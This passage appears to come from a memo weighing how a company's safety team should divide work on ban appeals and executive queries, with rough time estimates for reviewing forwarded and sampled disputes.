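The team may also lose early warning of misuse. Someone appealing against a ban may have been asking how to grow a dangerous virus, and a content specialist might not recognise the question. Suppose the content team handles 600 disputes a week and forwards the 20 that mention weapons, hacking or a model acting without permission. A safety specialist who spent 15 minutes on each would need five hours. Reviewing a random sample of 20 others would take another five hours and might reveal what the content team was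 missing. The two reviews together would take a quarter of one person's 40-hour week, whereas three people handled disputes before.

If the safety team gives up executive queries, it also loses a way to learn what worries the chief executive and a chance to mention severe hazards in passing. The leader should therefore keep the eight meetings a quarter on severe hazards, whoever answers the queries. The company should also check the calendars again after six months, because reporters and executives will still be able to call the safety team directly.
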